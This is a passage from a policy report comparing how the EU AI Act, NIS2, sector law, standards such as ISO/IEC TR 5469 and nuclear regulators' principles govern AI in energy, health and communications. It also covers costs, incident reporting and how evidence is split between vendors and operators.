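The last row shows a weakness in the definition. An AI system that runs equipment may face fewer duties than one that only watches for danger, even though its mistakes can do as much damage. A provider can also exempt a listed system by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

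The Omnibus further narrows the concept of a safety component. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* places the change in a new Article 6(1a), which applies from August 2028. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* advises providers to check whether systems they had classified as safety components still qualify.

### What the Act requires, and from whom

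Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, and monitor the system after sale. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and ensure that it is suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. The operator, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

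For critical infrastructure, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and no outside body has to examine the gas-valve model before a utility installs it. The duties are binding and an authority can demand the documents later, but the evidence before use still comes from the provider. The objection to unaudited promises therefore applies to part of the Act as well.

A system put on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the Act's duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The Legal 500 notes that this is judged by type and model, so a vendor may be able to keep selling an unchanged design for years. Where controllers stay in service for decades, a unit of that design installed in 2030 could still be running outside the Act in 2050. A vendor might also leave a known weakness in a model because fixing it would require a significant redesign, which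 would trigger the duties.

The AI Act sits alongside NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity that each member state puts into national law. NIS2 covers most medium-sized and large companies in energy, health and digital infrastructure, among other organisations. They must manage the risks to their networks and suppliers, and send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. An AI system that misses overloads because of poor training data may never cause a NIS2 incident, because nobody has compromised the network. If an attacker causes a serious disruption through a high-risk system, the operator may have to report it under NIS2 and the vendor under the AI Act, though each knows only some of the facts.

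Medical device law is stricter about outside checks. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government to assess products. The AI Act adds its own requirements to that assessment. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act applies directly to medical devices and radio equipment, but relies on sector laws to include AI requirements for cars, aircraft and trains. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the European Commission may still reduce the Act's requirements for medical devices where the device rules already give equivalent protection.

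The Omnibus moved industrial machinery into the group that relies on sector law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines* describes this as a way to avoid overlapping duties. The Commission still has to write the AI requirements for machinery, and until they apply, the forklift's maker has no binding AI-specific duties for its brake. Removing the overlap is reasonable, but legislators could have kept the old duties in force until the new ones were ready.

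### Standards and the nuclear regulators

Binding rules usually set goals and leave technical standards to explain how to meet them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, connects AI with functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- In Class I, engineers can apply the existing functional safety standards in full.
- In Class II, they can't, but they can identify other methods that reduce the risk enough.
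- In Class III, no such methods are known.

TR 5469 also distinguishes AI that makes a safety decision from AI that can't affect the safety function. This distinction supports the battery design, in which only the switch and the trusted controller have to meet the strict target. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to include requirements.

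The telecommunications standards body ETSI has turned its baseline security requirements for AI into a European standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover the life of a system from design to disposal, with requirements for developers, system operators and those who control the data. A mobile operator could write the standard into a contract and ask the vendor for evidence that it meets each requirement. But the standard covers only security, so a vendor could meet every requirement and still supply two radio applications that conflict with each other and cut off callers.

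Nuclear power shows how law can be strict about approval and flexible about method. In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The principles relate the level of scrutiny to how serious the consequences of a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. They advise developers to build on established safety engineering and to consider human factors, the system's architecture and its whole life cycle.

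The principles add no new legal duties, but a nuclear operator needs the regulator's permission for changes that significantly affect safety. The operator can choose its own methods, and the regulator can still refuse permission. This arrangement answers the objection that binding rules can't cope with varied equipment. However, it is expensive because the regulator needs specialists who can judge each operator's argument. Substations and radio masts far outnumber reactors, so covering them in the same way would probably take many more specialists.

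### Who approves AI in each sector

The table compares the usual position in the United States and the EU. The EU entries for energy and communications apply from December 2027, and only to safety components.

| | Energy (except nuclear) | Health | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | US: the utility; NERC and its regional bodies audit compliance with grid standards. EU: the provider assesses itself | US: the FDA, if the software counts as a medical device. EU: usually a notified body | US: the operator. EU: the provider assesses itself |
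| What evidence | US: records of security and reliability, but no set tests of the model. EU: documents on risks, data, tests and oversight | Evidence of safety and performance for a stated medical use | US: no set evidence about the model. EU: as for energy |
| Before or after deployment | US: mostly after. EU: before, then monitoring | Before sale, then monitoring | US: after, through reports on large outages. EU: before, then monitoring |
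| What triggers re-approval | US: no outside approval to renew; changes to a recorded baseline need the utility's authorisation. EU: a substantial modification | A significant change, unless an approved plan covers it | US: nothing specific to AI. EU: a substantial modification |

Health is the only one of the three sectors where an outsider normally examines the evidence before a system is used, but American law exempts some software that advises clinicians if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Energy and communications depend more on reports made after something has gone wrong. This works for visible, reversible faults such as dropped calls, but it works badly for rare blackouts, because the first report may come only after the accident that prior approval is meant to prevent.

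### How voluntary guidance becomes compulsory

A framework published as voluntary may not stay voluntary. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, US government contractors now have to follow some NIST publications that began as guidance. Regulators and plaintiffs could also use the Cyber AI Profile to judge whether a company took reasonable care, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. A utility that ignores the profile might have to explain why in court after an accident, even if it broke no law.

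Voluntary guidance has more force than its critics allow, because courts and buyers can hold companies to it. But a court acts only after someone has been harmed, and a purchasing rule binds only the companies that sell to that buyer. Operators also can't know in advance which of several overlapping frameworks a judge will choose, so companies that want certainty have their own reason to prefer a short binding rule.

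### Compliance, cost and effect

None of these instruments has a track record showing whether it prevents harm. The EU's high-risk duties don't apply yet, NIST's two profiles are unfinished, and EPRI is still building its toolkit. Operators can already follow the joint principles for OT, but they don't have to report whether they do, so the guidance produces no compliance figures.

Related practice gives some evidence that both voluntary frameworks and binding rules can fail. CSIRO found unapproved chatbots in Australian infrastructure companies, which suggests that a company's own rules achieve little unless someone enforces them. But the Nimrod's safety case showed that requiring evidence doesn't make the evidence good. University researchers, not a regulator, published the poor results of Epic's first sepsis model.

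There are also few cost figures. Founding members of EPRI's scheme pay between $30,000 and $80,000 over two years, depending on their size, and each contributes about 80 hours of specialists' time. This covers helping to write the framework, not assessing a system with it. For the AI Act, the Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The Commission made this estimate before the standards existed, and a small vendor with no quality management system would pay far more.

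Measuring the effect will be difficult even after the duties apply, because binding rules also change how many incidents companies report. Suppose a new law reduces incidents in a sector from 300 a year to 100, and its reporting duty raises the share that companies disclose from 20 to 90 per cent. Reported incidents would rise from 60 to 90, so the law would appear to have failed. Regulators could avoid this mistake by requiring reports for a year or two before the other duties begin. They could also audit a random sample of companies to estimate how many incidents go unreported.

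### When vendor and operator each hold half the evidence

A sound product can still be unsafe at a particular site. The maker of stroke-detection software knows which scanners it used in testing and the hospital knows which scanners it owns, so neither can show alone that the software works in that hospital. EPRI therefore divides its evidence into a provider's part, which covers the product's version, purpose, limitations and validation, and a deployer's part, which covers local permissions, connections, training and monitoring.

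Under voluntary frameworks, the operator carries most of the burden, since it has to obtain the vendor's half by contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest what to ask for:

- details of every AI feature, the software in it and where the model is hosted
- notice if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- a policy on whether the vendor may train models on the plant's data
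- the ability to run without a constant internet connection, and to switch AI features off

A national grid company can refuse to buy without these terms, but a rural cooperative with ten engineers usually can't, even though its customers depend on their electricity just as much. Smaller utilities could benefit if the members of EPRI's scheme all ask vendors for the same file, because a vendor that has written it once can give it to everyone.

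The AI Act moves more of the burden to the provider, but an operator can become the provider without intending to. This happens if it gives a general-purpose model a high-risk purpose, for example by letting a language model decide when to close a gas valve. The operator would then need documentation on the data and the design, most of which the model's developer holds. The developer has to give companies that build on its model some information about the model's capabilities and limits, but not its full training records. An operator that can't supply the missing documentation should not let the model control the valve, as the OT guidance also advises.

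Who holds the evidence also matters after an accident. According to MeriTalk, participants at NIST's workshop on AI incidents stressed that responders need clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence. A contract signed years earlier may provide neither, and a vendor that fears a lawsuit has little reason to volunteer its logs.

A binding rule would add most to the voluntary frameworks by requiring vendors to disclose test conditions, known limits and version changes, and to preserve records after an incident. Legislators could require this without prescribing how anyone designs or tests a model. The rule would apply equally to a gas valve and a radio mast, so the variety of equipment is a weak argument against it. Vendors would object that disclosure exposes trade secrets and helps attackers. That is a good reason to restrict who sees the most sensitive records, but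 not to withhold them from the operator's investigators.
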